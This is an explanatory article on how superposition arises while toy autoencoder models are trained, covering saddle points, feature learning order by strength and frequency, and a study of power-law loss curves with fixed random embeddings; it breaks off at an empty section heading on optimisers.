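# How superposition forms during the training of toy models

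## The toy model and how it is trained

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The layer turns its input into a list of m numbers, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's floppy ear in an image, that the layer records as a direction in that space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than m features must let some of their directions overlap. When one feature is present, the layer then also weakly registers others that are absent. Overlapping features are hard to separate and list, which is a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what networks compute internally.

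In a large language model, nobody knows in advance what the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by training very small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen themselves. Researchers have continued to use their model. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) ran it with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time, and found that it represented more features than it had dimensions at every width they plotted. Most research on the model describes the finished network rather than how the features reached their final arrangement during training.

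### The model and its data

The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. The model squeezes x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, and b holds one adjustable number, called a bias, for each feature. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

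Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the vector that represents feature i in the hidden space. Its length is near 1 when the model represents the feature and near 0 when the model has dropped it. Before the bias and the ReLU, output i is the sum over all j of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ, where the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This sum includes the feature's own value multiplied by the squared length of Wᵢ. The other active features add terms that depend on how much their directions overlap with Wᵢ, and these terms are called interference.

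Elhage and colleagues chose to decode with the transpose of W because a separate decoding matrix would give two candidates for "the direction of feature i". The transpose would also undo W exactly if the columns were perpendicular and of length 1, though n columns in m dimensions can only approximate this. They add that it works in practice. With this choice, the output depends on W only through WᵀW, which contains the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Rotating all the columns together therefore doesn't change the output, so their overall orientation after training is arbitrary.

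As for the data, each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of the rest. With 20 features and S = 0.9, an average input has two active features. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the squared error weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one of the original experiments, Iᵢ was 0.7ⁱ, so each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. Many later studies, including Guo and colleagues', make all features equally important.

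How the model represents features depends heavily on their sparsity, S. Elhage and colleagues trained it on five features of unequal importance with two hidden dimensions. On dense data, the model represented only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

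### Two features on one axis

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. With W = [1, −1] and both biases set to zero, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, so the two features share one axis and point in opposite directions.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden number h | Before ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | (−0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) | 0 |
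| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.18 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.28 |

When only one feature is active, it causes negative interference at the other feature's output, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. When both are active, they partly or completely cancel. In the last row, the hidden number is the same as for an all-zero input, so no decoder could recover the two values.

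Whether sharing the axis reduces error depends on how often the two features are on together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error for features that are either on (with probability p) or off. Sharing the axis gives an average error of 2p², because errors occur only when both features are on. Giving the axis to one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an average error of p, so sharing is better when p is below one half. They note that outputting the dropped feature's average value instead of zero, which a positive bias allows, slightly reduces the error of not sharing and lowers the break-even point to one third. Either way, sharing is better for rare features, since p² shrinks much faster than p.

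The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. For the model without its ReLU, Elhage and colleagues give a loss of roughly this form:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum rewards representing a feature and the second penalises every overlap, of either sign. Under that penalty it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. Put the ReLU back, look at inputs with one feature active at value 1, and the formula becomes:

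Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps no longer add to the loss. A plane can hold four directions with no positive overlap between any two (two opposite pairs at right angles), but adding a fifth always creates a positive overlap.

A negative bias helps remove interference. Suppose two columns of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3. When feature 1 is fully active, it produces a false 0.3 at feature 2, which a bias of −0.3 at feature 2 removes. But the same bias reduces feature 2's own output from 1 to 0.7 when it is fully active, and reduces any value below 0.3 to zero. Longer columns can restore some of the lost signal but also increase the interference, so the best setting is a compromise.

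### The high-sparsity limit

The formula with the ReLU covers only inputs with a single active feature, but these are nearly all that matter when the data is very sparse. Grouping inputs by their number of active features gives the loss as SⁿL₀ + Sⁿ⁻¹(1 − S)L₁ + …, where Lₖ is the contribution from inputs with k active features. As S approaches 1, the terms with two or more active features become negligible. L₀, the term for empty inputs, only penalises positive biases.

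Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, take sparsity to its limit. They pick one feature at random, give it a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and set all the others to zero, so exactly one feature is active in every input. From here on, "the high-sparsity limit" refers to this setup. Taken literally, S → 1 would produce almost nothing but blank inputs, which their recipe leaves out. The setup gives an exact formula for the loss. However, two features are never active together, and that was the only source of error in the table above, so results from this limit don't automatically hold for moderately sparse data.

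### Gradient descent, saddles and plateaus

Training starts from initial weights, often small random ones, and improves them by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, points in the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. In practice people usually use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of inputs and so makes the path noisy. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 inputs in batches of 20, a step size of 0.005 and 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit in which the steps shrink to zero and the weights move smoothly according to dw/dt = −∇L(w).

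The two-feature model is small enough to draw. Fix the biases at zero, call the two weights w₁ and w₂, and use data from the high-sparsity limit with equal importance. Up to a constant factor, which only changes the units of time, the loss is

L = (1 − w₁²)² + (1 − w₂²)² + 2·ReLU(w₁w₂)²

The loss forms a landscape over the (w₁, w₂) plane. Its lowest points are (1, −1) and the mirror image (−1, 1), where the two features point in opposite directions and the loss is zero. The gradient is zero at both, so they are critical points. Another critical point is (1, 0), where the model represents the first feature perfectly and ignores the second, at a loss of 1. This point is a saddle, because changing w₁ in either direction raises the loss, while making w₂ negative lowers it.

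Gradient flow that starts right beside that saddle, at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.001, moves very slowly at first, because the slope in the w₂ direction is proportional to w₂ when w₂ is small. The loss falls by only 2 per cent in the first 1.15 units of time, a flat stretch called a plateau, and then drops from 0.81 to 0.01 in about 0.55 units. Starting ten times closer to the saddle lengthens the plateau by about 0.58 units but doesn't change the speed of the drop.

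With w₂ = +0.001, the drop never happens. When both weights have the same sign, the loss simplifies to 1 + (1 − w₁² − w₂²)², which can't go below 1, and gradient flow cannot cross the axis. Adding trainable biases or more dimensions changes the landscape, but poor minima also exist outside this limit. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss of the bias-free two-weight model exactly for general sparsity. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, he found two distinct minima, even after counting mirror images as one. When the features are dense and both important, a solution appears with both weights near 1/√2, so the model confuses the two features instead of representing them in opposite directions.

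Larger networks show the same pattern of plateaus and sudden drops in loss. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes training from very small weights as starting near a saddle at the origin, where all weights are zero. Training stays near this saddle until it escapes along some direction and the loss drops suddenly. If the network is still too simple to fit the data, it then approaches another saddle at a lower loss. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results exist for linear networks and for some two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but proving the pattern over a whole training run remains an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

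In the toy model, Chen and colleagues see plateaus in the loss separated by sudden drops. They call a move from near one critical point to near another a dynamical transition. But a plateau alone is weak evidence of a saddle. If a bias is so negative that its output is zero on every input, the gradient for that bias is also zero, and the loss is flat in that direction, with no lower point nearby.

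### Early or late?

Elhage and colleagues were mainly interested in fully trained networks, but they also asked whether models use superposition from early in training or only later, once they run short of room for more features. They reported two striking observations about training and left the detailed investigation to others.

The two-weight model can learn its features together or one after the other, depending on the initial weights. When the weights start at (0.001, −0.001), they grow at the same rate, so the features share the axis from the outset and the loss falls from 2 to 0 in a single drop. When they start at (0.1, −0.0001), the first feature is half learned (w₁² = ½) by about time 0.6, while the second is still negligible. The weights then stay near the saddle at (1, 0) for a while, and the second feature is half learned only at about time 2.3, on an axis the first already uses.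 Both runs end at the same weights with the same loss, so we can't tell from the finished model which path training took.

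## Why features are learned one after another

The two-weight model learned one feature long before the other because that feature's weight started a thousand times larger. Initial weights are rarely that uneven. More often, the features themselves differ. Some count for more in the loss, and some appear more often in the data. A short calculation shows how these differences set the order in which features are learned. It leaves out the ReLU because the model can then be solved exactly, and most of the theory of learning in stages began with models of this kind.

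### The one-feature equation

Remove the ReLU, shift each feature so that its average is zero, and let the features vary independently. Write vⱼ for the variance of feature j. The average loss is then

L = ½ Σᵢ Iᵢvᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iᵢvⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

This is the linear formula from the previous section with the variances written out and a factor of ½ that only changes the units of time. The strength of feature i, written λᵢ, is its importance times its variance, Iᵢvᵢ. While all the columns are tiny, the overlap terms in the second sum are negligible because each is a product of four small numbers. Each feature therefore starts growing as if it were the only one.

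So take one feature with a single weight w. Its loss is ½λ(1 − w²)², and gradient flow gives

dw/dt = 2λw(1 − w²)

The output for this feature is w² times its true value, so s = w² measures how much of it the model has learned, from 0 to 1. Since ds/dt = 2w·dw/dt,

ds/dt = 4λs(1 − s)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing until it runs out of room. If s starts at s₀, the solution is

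s(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀)·e^(−4λt))

Setting s to ½ gives the time at which the feature is half learned:

t½ = ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) / (4λ)

A feature with twice the strength reaches the half-learned point in half the time. The initial weight matters much less because the time depends on it only logarithmically. With λ = 2, the formula also reproduces the half-learned times of the two-weight runs in the previous section.

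Here are the learning times for three features of unit variance in a model with room for all three. Each feature is 30 per cent less important than the one before.

| Strength λ | Half learned, s₀ = 0.0001 | From 10% to 90% learned | Half learned, s₀ = 0.00000001 | From 10% to 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 to 4.1 | 6.6 | 5.8 to 7.4 |
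| 0.49 | 4.7 | 3.6 to 5.8 | 9.4 | 8.3 to 10.5 |

A feature takes about 1.1/λ to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, whatever its starting value s₀. The delay before this rise grows with ln(1/s₀), and so does the gap between one feature and the next. With s₀ = 0.0001, each feature starts rising before the stronger one has finished, so the loss curve bends but doesn't form distinct steps. With the smaller starting value, the strongest feature is 90 per cent learned at time 5.2, and the next doesn't reach 10 per cent until 5.8. The loss therefore falls in steps, from about 1.1 to near 0.6, then near 0.25, then zero.

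During each flat stretch of the loss curve, training is near a saddle point where some features have s = 1 and the rest have s = 0. The features near s = 0 grow at different rates during this time, but the loss barely changes. For example, with s₀ = 0.0001, the strongest feature reaches s = 0.0054 by time 1 and the next strongest reaches 0.0016. The ratio between them grows from 1 to more than 3, while the loss falls by about 0.6 per cent.

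### Why the linear model stops at m features

Once a feature has grown, the overlap terms matter. Suppose that all variances equal v, that the model has learned feature i with a column Wᵢ of length 1, and that feature k is still tiny. Feature k's own term in the loss makes its column grow at the rate 2Iₖv. The overlap penalty shrinks the part of that column that lies along Wᵢ at the rate (Iᵢ + Iₖ)v. The net growth rate of that part is therefore (Iₖ − Iᵢ)v, which is negative whenever feature i is more important than feature k. The part perpendicular to Wᵢ keeps growing at the full rate of 2Iₖv.

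New features are therefore learned in directions that no learned feature is using. Once the model has learned m features, no unused directions remain, and the columns of all remaining features shrink in every direction. If a less important feature occupies a direction first, a more important one grows there instead of shrinking and replaces it. The linear model ends with the m most important features in perpendicular directions and never reaches superposition.

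*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the same behaviour for linear networks with separate encoding and decoding weights. It splits the relation between inputs and outputs into modes, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode follows its own logistic curve, in a time inversely proportional to its strength. The paper's equation has a 2 where the one above has a 4, because in the toy model a single weight both encodes and decodes, so it receives the gradient contributions from both.

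They also describe what a narrow hidden layer does. When the layer has room for only N of the r modes, each choice of N modes gives a family of critical points, and only the family for the N strongest modes is stable. With 20 modes and five hidden units, one of the 15,504 possible choices is stable.

The exact solution assumes that the initial weights line up with the modes, but random weights don't. To test the solution without that alignment, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights. It learned 32 input patterns, each paired with a list of 1,000 properties. The learning curves stayed close to the exact solution. So did those of a network with nonlinear tanh units, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

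*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) states this picture as a general conjecture. As the size of the random initial weights shrinks towards zero, gradient flow should pass close to a series of saddles. The network's map has rank 1 at the first saddle and a higher rank at each later one, where rank is the number of independent directions the map uses. In one run, a four-layer network fitting a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 went through three plateaus.

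Their proof covers only the path from the saddle at the origin to the first saddle of rank 1. For networks with more than three layers, it guarantees that path only with probability at least one half. The whole conjecture also depends on the size of the initial weights. They show that in very wide networks with larger initial weights, training starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and the stages disappear.

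### What the ReLU changes

When the data is sparse, the linear calculation describes the start of training quite well because of the biases, even though the toy model has a ReLU and its features are not centred.

For example, a feature with importance 1 that is active in 10 per cent of inputs has an average value of 0.05 and a variance of about 0.031. At the start, the weights are so small that the feature's output is nearly constant, and training moves the bias towards 0.05, the best constant guess. This movement doesn't depend on the weights, so the bias reaches 0.05 within about five units of time. The feature takes about 75 units to be half learned, starting from s₀ = 0.0001.

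During the long wait in between, every output sits slightly above zero, where the ReLU has no effect, so the model behaves like the linear one, and the bias does the centring. This ends when interference pushes an output below zero, which here takes a negative overlap of about 0.05. By then, the strengths have been spreading the features apart for most of the wait.

The ReLU model behaves differently from the linear model once the first features have been learned. The simplest case is the high-sparsity limit with the biases held at zero, where only positive overlaps add to the loss. Suppose again that the model has learned feature i and that the column of the weaker feature k is still tiny. If that column has a positive component along Wᵢ, the component shrinks, as in the linear model. If the component is negative, the ReLU removes the interference and the component keeps growing at the full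 rate 2λₖ. A late feature can therefore share a dimension with an earlier one, as the second feature did in the two-weight run, and m dimensions can hold at most 2m features without positive overlap.

This is one way superposition can form during training. The strongest features take separate directions while there is room, and weaker ones are learned later in directions opposite them. But the rule only describes how a small column behaves next to large ones, so it doesn't explain what happens when several features grow large together, or how an arrangement that is already full reorganises.

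### Theories for nonlinear networks

Researchers have since looked for versions of this account that don't depend on solving the equations exactly. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) approximates training that starts from small weights with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The paper considers two-layer networks trained on squared error, whose output is a sum over hidden neurons and whose activation function outputs zero when its input is zero. At any moment, some neurons are active and the rest are dormant, with weights near zero.

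In the first step, the active neurons stay fixed while one dormant neuron is selected for activation. Each dormant neuron has a utility, which is the average product of its output and the error left by the active neurons. Gradient flow turns a small neuron's weights towards the direction of highest utility much faster than it lengthens them, so the loss stays flat. The algorithm adds up each neuron's utility over time and activates the neuron whose total first reaches a threshold set by its initial size. In the second step, all the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. An active neuron can also become dormant again during this step. The first step then repeats with the new error.

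The rule gives a jump at time ln(1/w₀)/(2λ) for the one-feature model. With w₀ = 0.01 and λ = 1, this is 2.3, the same as the half-learned time in the table.

Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches gradient flow, as the initial weights shrink to zero, for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. They only conjecture this for fully connected linear networks, though simulations support it. In their nonlinear example, a network with squaring units learns to add numbers on a 20-hour clock. The encoding used three cosine waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order, with one drop in the loss for each.

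Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, ask why the path should lead from one saddle to another at all. Their answer has three parts:

- A critical point of a narrow network is also a critical point of any wider one, with the extra units silent or duplicating others. The best a small network can do thus becomes a place where a larger one can stall.
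- Some settings of the weights make a wide network behave like a narrow one, and gradient flow never leaves them. If two hidden units have equal weights, for instance, they receive equal gradients and stay equal.
- Near a saddle, some part of the weights outgrows the rest, so training leaves close to one of these restricted paths, with one or a few more working units than before.

The architecture determines whether directions in the data or individual hidden units outgrow one another. When a hidden unit's response is linear in its incoming weights, the strongest direction in the data outgrows the others. When the response is quadratic, as in simple attention layers, the unit with the largest initial weights outgrows the others. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the quadratic case with the equation dv/dt = v². If two such units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the smaller is still at 0.08 when the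 larger reaches 1. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the smaller would have reached 0.9.

The toy model has linear hidden units, so it falls under the exponential case. That is why the two-weight run needed starting weights a thousandfold apart to learn two equally strong features at clearly different times. When the strengths differ clearly, modest differences in initial size barely affect the order. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths equal in their simulated linear networks, every plateau disappeared except the one at the start. This case leads to learning in parallel, which the next section covers. Larger initial weights also shortened the plateaus, though at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex.

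The researchers doubt that tanh networks with small initial weights move from saddle to saddle in general. These networks also begin by growing along a single direction. But a tanh network whose weights all lie along one direction doesn't behave like a network with one unit, so nothing steers it to the next saddle.

### How long the first wait lasts

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies how long training takes to escape the origin when some layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary scale. With one small layer, the escape time doesn't grow as ε shrinks. With two, it grows like ln(1/ε), and with r small layers, where r ≥ 3, it grows like 1/ε^(r−2). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore lengthens the escape time by half with two small layers, but tenfold with three. The network's total depth doesn't affect this scaling. The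 toy model uses W once to encode and once to decode, so it has two small layers, and the time at which a feature is half learned contains a logarithm, consistent with the rule.

Their other result is that when the target contains several nonlinear features, the network leaves the first saddle once, with all of the features growing together in fixed proportions. This does not rule out learning in stages in the toy model, because their networks have a single output. Near the origin, such a network can pick up only one vector of correlations between inputs and target, so it has only one direction to grow in. The toy model has an output for every feature, and each has its own strength.

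*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) divides the wait into two parts. First, the directions the network uses line up with those in the data within a fixed time, while the loss stays at its initial value. The strengths of those directions then emerge on a timescale that grows with the logarithm of one over the initial size. At any moment in this second phase, the network has learned the modes stronger than some threshold, up to the number its hidden layer can hold, and the threshold falls in inverse proportion to time. The analysis includes hidden layers too narrow for the whole target, as in the toy model.

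They find that the steps merge into a continuous process as the number of dimensions grows. In the one-feature equation, features of strength 1 and 0.99 that start from s₀ = 0.0001 are half learned only 0.02 units of time apart, but each takes 1.1 units to rise, so their rises overlap almost entirely. A model with hundreds of features of slightly different strengths can therefore learn them in strict order and still have a smooth loss curve.

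### Where the theory fits the toy model

None of these theorems covers the toy model as it stands. The closest result with a ReLU is in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens*, where Nguyen (2021) studied networks that reconstruct their input and, like the toy model, decode with the transpose of the encoding weights. He proved that they first learn the directions in which the data varies most, and later those in which it varies less. But his networks have far more hidden neurons than inputs, so they don't have to compress their input, and with a ReLU they end up computing a nearly linear map.

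| Work | What the toy model shares with its setting | Where the toy model differs |
|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | Squared error, small initial weights, a sum over hidden units | A ReLU and biases act after the sum; one set of weights encodes and decodes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear hidden units; their general form allows further processing after the sum | Their analysis of growth rates leaves out an output ReLU and shared weights |
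| Rawal and DeWeese | Squared error, two small layers | Many outputs; uncentred inputs; a ReLU, which is not smooth |
| Martin and colleagues | A hidden layer too narrow for the target | A ReLU; shared weights; their decoding weights start at exactly zero |
| Nguyen | Shared weights, a ReLU, rebuilding the input | The ReLU acts on the output; the hidden layer is narrow; the data is sparse and never negative |

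Some of the structure carries over to the toy model. Its output depends on W only through the dot products between columns, so gradient flow moves each column along a weighted sum of the columns. If all the columns lie on one line, they stay on it, even with the ReLU, biases and shared weights. A critical point of the model with one hidden dimension is therefore also a critical point of the model with two, as in the account by Zhang and colleagues.

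The larger mismatch is that each stage in these theories adds one or a few hidden units, or equivalently more rank, while a toy model can represent more features than its rank. A model with two hidden dimensions cannot go beyond rank 2, yet it can represent five features. The theories therefore explain how the model fills its dimensions, before features have to share them, but not what happens once both dimensions are in use, including the polygon transitions described later.

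Work on deeper ReLU networks doesn't fill this gap. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that the best escape route from the origin favours low rank in the deeper layers, with the largest singular value in layer ℓ exceeding the others by a factor of at least ℓ^¼. That factor is 2 in layer 16 but only about 1.2 in layer 2, so the result is weak for a two-layer model. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* is more relevant to the later stages. It proves that near a saddle where some neurons have weights of zero, the weights of those neurons stay small for a long time but settle into a direction. The same process occurs in the one-feature model, but here the network has already learned something. The paper's account of what the network does after leaving the saddle is based on experiments.

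### Rare features come late

Strength is importance times variance, and variance depends on how often a feature appears. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform between 0 and 1, its variance is p/3 − p²/4, or roughly p/3 when p is small, so a feature that appears a tenth as often grows about ten times more slowly. With importance 1 and s₀ = 0.0001, a feature active in 10 per cent of inputs is half learned after about 75 units of time, and one active in 1 per cent after about 700. To be half learned at the same time, the rarer feature would need to be about nine times as important.

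A training step cannot make a feature's column grow if the feature never appears in that step's batch. With 20 inputs to a batch, a feature active in 10 per cent of inputs is missing from about one batch in eight, while a feature active in 1 per cent is missing from four in five. This reasoning applies to plain gradient descent. Optimisers that rescale the gradient for each weight can change how quickly features are learned relative to one another, as the next section describes.

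The standard toy model gives every feature the same sparsity, so within one model only importance can set the order. Frequency differs only between models trained at different sparsities, and comparing those models can be misleading. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the experiments of Elhage and colleagues across a range of sparsities, with all features equally important. The control models had 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, which is enough room for every feature, so a fully trained control should show no superposition.

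After 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of the features at sparsity 0.95 appeared to be in superposition, and about 82 per cent at sparsity 0.99. When Bal ran the same cases for 8,000 steps, the superposition disappeared. Every feature had its own dimension in all three random seeds, and the loss was close to zero. According to Bal, the gradient for a rare feature arrives in few batches, so training needs more steps at high sparsity than at low sparsity.

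Unfinished training looks like superposition on his measure, feature dimensionality, which is the fraction of a hidden dimension that a feature has to itself. He counted anything between 0.1 and 0.9 as superposed. The measure ignores the overall size of the weights. Twenty random columns of similar length in 20 dimensions are not perpendicular, and a quick calculation gives them an average dimensionality of about 0.51. Two features sharing one dimension in opposite directions each score 0.5, so a model that has learned nothing looks much like one full of such pairs.

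The error is easy to miss because we also expect superposition at high sparsity. The control revealed it only because it had enough dimensions for every feature. In a model with more features than dimensions, the result of stopping training equally early would have looked plausible.

A similar doubt applies to features that seem absent. Bal also trained a model with 32 features and eight dimensions at sparsity 0.95, with each feature 10 per cent less important than the one before. It represented 22 features, far more than the eight a linear model could hold, and the columns of the 10 least important had shrunk to almost nothing. Interference can cause that, but so can slow growth. The last feature has about 4 per cent of the first one's importance, so it would take about 26 times as long to grow even without interference. Training for longer and checking whether the small columns are still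 growing would distinguish the two causes.

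## When features are learned together instead

In the one-feature equation, each feature grows at a rate set by its own strength, so features are learned in order of strength. This order weakens if the features share weights, because learning one feature then also changes the output for others. It can also weaken if the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, ignores the size of the gradients.

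### A bottleneck that mixes the features from the start

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of shared weights by training a student network to copy the outputs of a fixed teacher. The input has 1,024 features, and feature i is active with a probability proportional to i^(−a), so later features are rarer. The probabilities add up to 1, so inputs have one active feature on average. Each active feature's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The teacher multiplies feature i by i^(−b). When b = 0, the teacher returns its input unchanged, so the student's task is the same as the toy model's. A larger b makes later features count for less.

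The full-width student computes Bx, where B is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix that starts near zero. The narrow student first squeezes the input into K numbers:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(WᵀBh + c)

Here B is only K × K, and c holds one bias per feature. Training adjusts B and c but not W, whose 1,024 columns are random unit vectors. Because K is less than 1,024, the features are in superposition before training begins.

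### The loss curve without superposition

In the full-width student, each feature has its own entry sᵢ on the diagonal of B, which should end at i^(−b). Gradient flow gives

dsᵢ/dt = λᵢ(i^(−b) − sᵢ), with λᵢ proportional to i^(−a)

Training adjusts only one layer, so each entry changes fastest at the very start instead of following the logistic equation, and there is no saddle to delay learning. The features still finish in order because their rates differ so much. With a = 1.1, the last feature learns 2,048 times more slowly than the first.

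Each feature's share of the loss is its frequency times its squared error, so the total is

L(t) ∝ Σᵢ i^(−(a+2b)) e^(−2λᵢt)

At time t, the student has learned the features with λᵢt well above 1 and has barely started on those with λᵢt well below 1. The boundary between them sits at a feature number i_c that grows like t^(1/a). Nearly all the remaining loss comes from beyond this boundary, and adding up i^(−(a+2b)) from i_c onwards gives something proportional to i_c^(1−a−2b). Substituting t^(1/a) for i_c gives a power law:

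L(t) ∝ t^(−α), with α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

The derivation needs a + 2b to exceed 1 and the boundary to be far from both ends of the list. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that exponents fitted to their full-width runs match the formula. Here is what it predicts for some values in their range:

| a | b | Predicted α | Time needed to halve the loss again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 2,048 times as long |
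| 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 8 times as long |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 times as long |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 3.6 times as long |
| any | 0.5 | 1 | twice as long |

### The loss curve with superposition

In the middle of training, the narrow students' loss instead fell with an exponent of about 1, whatever the values of a and b. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, this is more than ten times the predicted 0.09. The paper calls the change a universal acceleration. The experiments covered a from 1.1 to 2.0, b from 0 to 0.5 and K from 32 to 1,024, though some example curves go down to a = 0.5. The plotted exponents come from students with K of 128, 256 and 512.

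That description is too strong. At b = 0.5, the largest value tested, the formula already gives an exponent of 1 (last row of the table), so superposition doesn't improve the exponent. For larger b the formula gives more than 1, and superposition would slow learning if the narrow students stayed at 1.

The tenfold figure also compares a measured exponent with a formula that assumes infinitely many features. With a = 1.1, the tail is heavy enough that cutting it off at feature 1,024 changes the result. Evaluating the sum for 1,024 features gives a local exponent of about 0.34 by the time the boundary reaches feature 32, and the curve keeps steepening after that. The real gap between the two students is therefore smaller than tenfold for much of training. Some gap remains, since with K = 512 the narrow student's loss dips clearly below the theoretical full-width curve in mid-training.

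### Why the rare features keep up

The better evidence for parallel learning comes from plotting each feature's loss separately. In the full-width student, the losses fall in order of frequency, with those of the rare features staying flat for a long time. In the narrow student, the curves stay close together as they fall. The matrix B shows the same difference. At time 1,000, the full-width student had learned about 400 of its 1,024 diagonal entries and left the rest near their starting values, while the narrow student had spread its weights over the whole matrix.

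Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute this to mixing, in which every entry of B receives a signal from common and rare features alike. We can roughly estimate the effect at the start of training, when B is near zero, by setting b = 0 and ignoring the ReLU. When feature i appears, the update raises feature i's output. It also raises feature j's response to its own input, in proportion to the square of the overlap between the two features' columns. That square is never negative, and for random columns it averages 1/K. With a = 1.1 and K = 256, the rarest feature gets about 45 times as much early growth from other features' appearances as from its own. The growth rates of the most and least common features then differ by a factor of about 46 instead of 2,048.

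None of this explains why the exponent is 1. The paper solves a version without the ReLU and, averaging over random embeddings, finds that all of B approaches its target at a single rate proportional to (1,024/K)². The features would then be learned together, but B approaches its target exponentially rather than as a power law. The average also describes individual embeddings poorly when a few features dominate the data, and at a = 2 the most common feature accounts for about 61 per cent of all activations. Chen, Chen and colleagues say that the exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and bias, and they leave its origin as an open question.

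The ReLU and bias also complicate the comparison, because the full-width student has neither. Separating their effect from that of width would require a full-width run with a ReLU and bias. The exponent comes from fitting a power law plus a constant over roughly a factor of ten in time, which is a short range for distinguishing a true power law from a similar curve.

An exponent of 1 doesn't prove parallel learning either. If frequencies fall exponentially down the list of features, the theory for the full-width student also predicts a loss falling roughly as 1/t, even though that student learns the features in order. A fit to the exact sum gave an exponent of 0.98. Telling the two cases apart requires the per-feature curves.

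The narrow student learns faster early on, but its loss levels off at a floor set by its width K, while the full-width student can reach zero loss. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, this floor fell roughly as K^(−1.3), so doubling the width cut it by a factor of about 2.5.

### Why this doesn't settle how superposition forms

Since W is fixed and random, these experiments show how superposition changes learning but can't show how it forms. Chen, Chen and colleagues repeated the case a = 1.1, b = 0 with trainable encoding and decoding weights. The exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for K of 128, 256 and 512, and the loss was slightly lower. But these runs also began with random embeddings that mixed the features, so training didn't have to create the overlaps before parallel learning could begin.

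The toy model has no equivalent of B, and its features grow independently while their columns are tiny. The early order can therefore survive even though the hidden layer is narrow. In the student, sharing lets rare features keep up, but nothing similar happens in the toy model until the columns have grown and begun to interfere.

### Optimisers that ignore the size of the gradient

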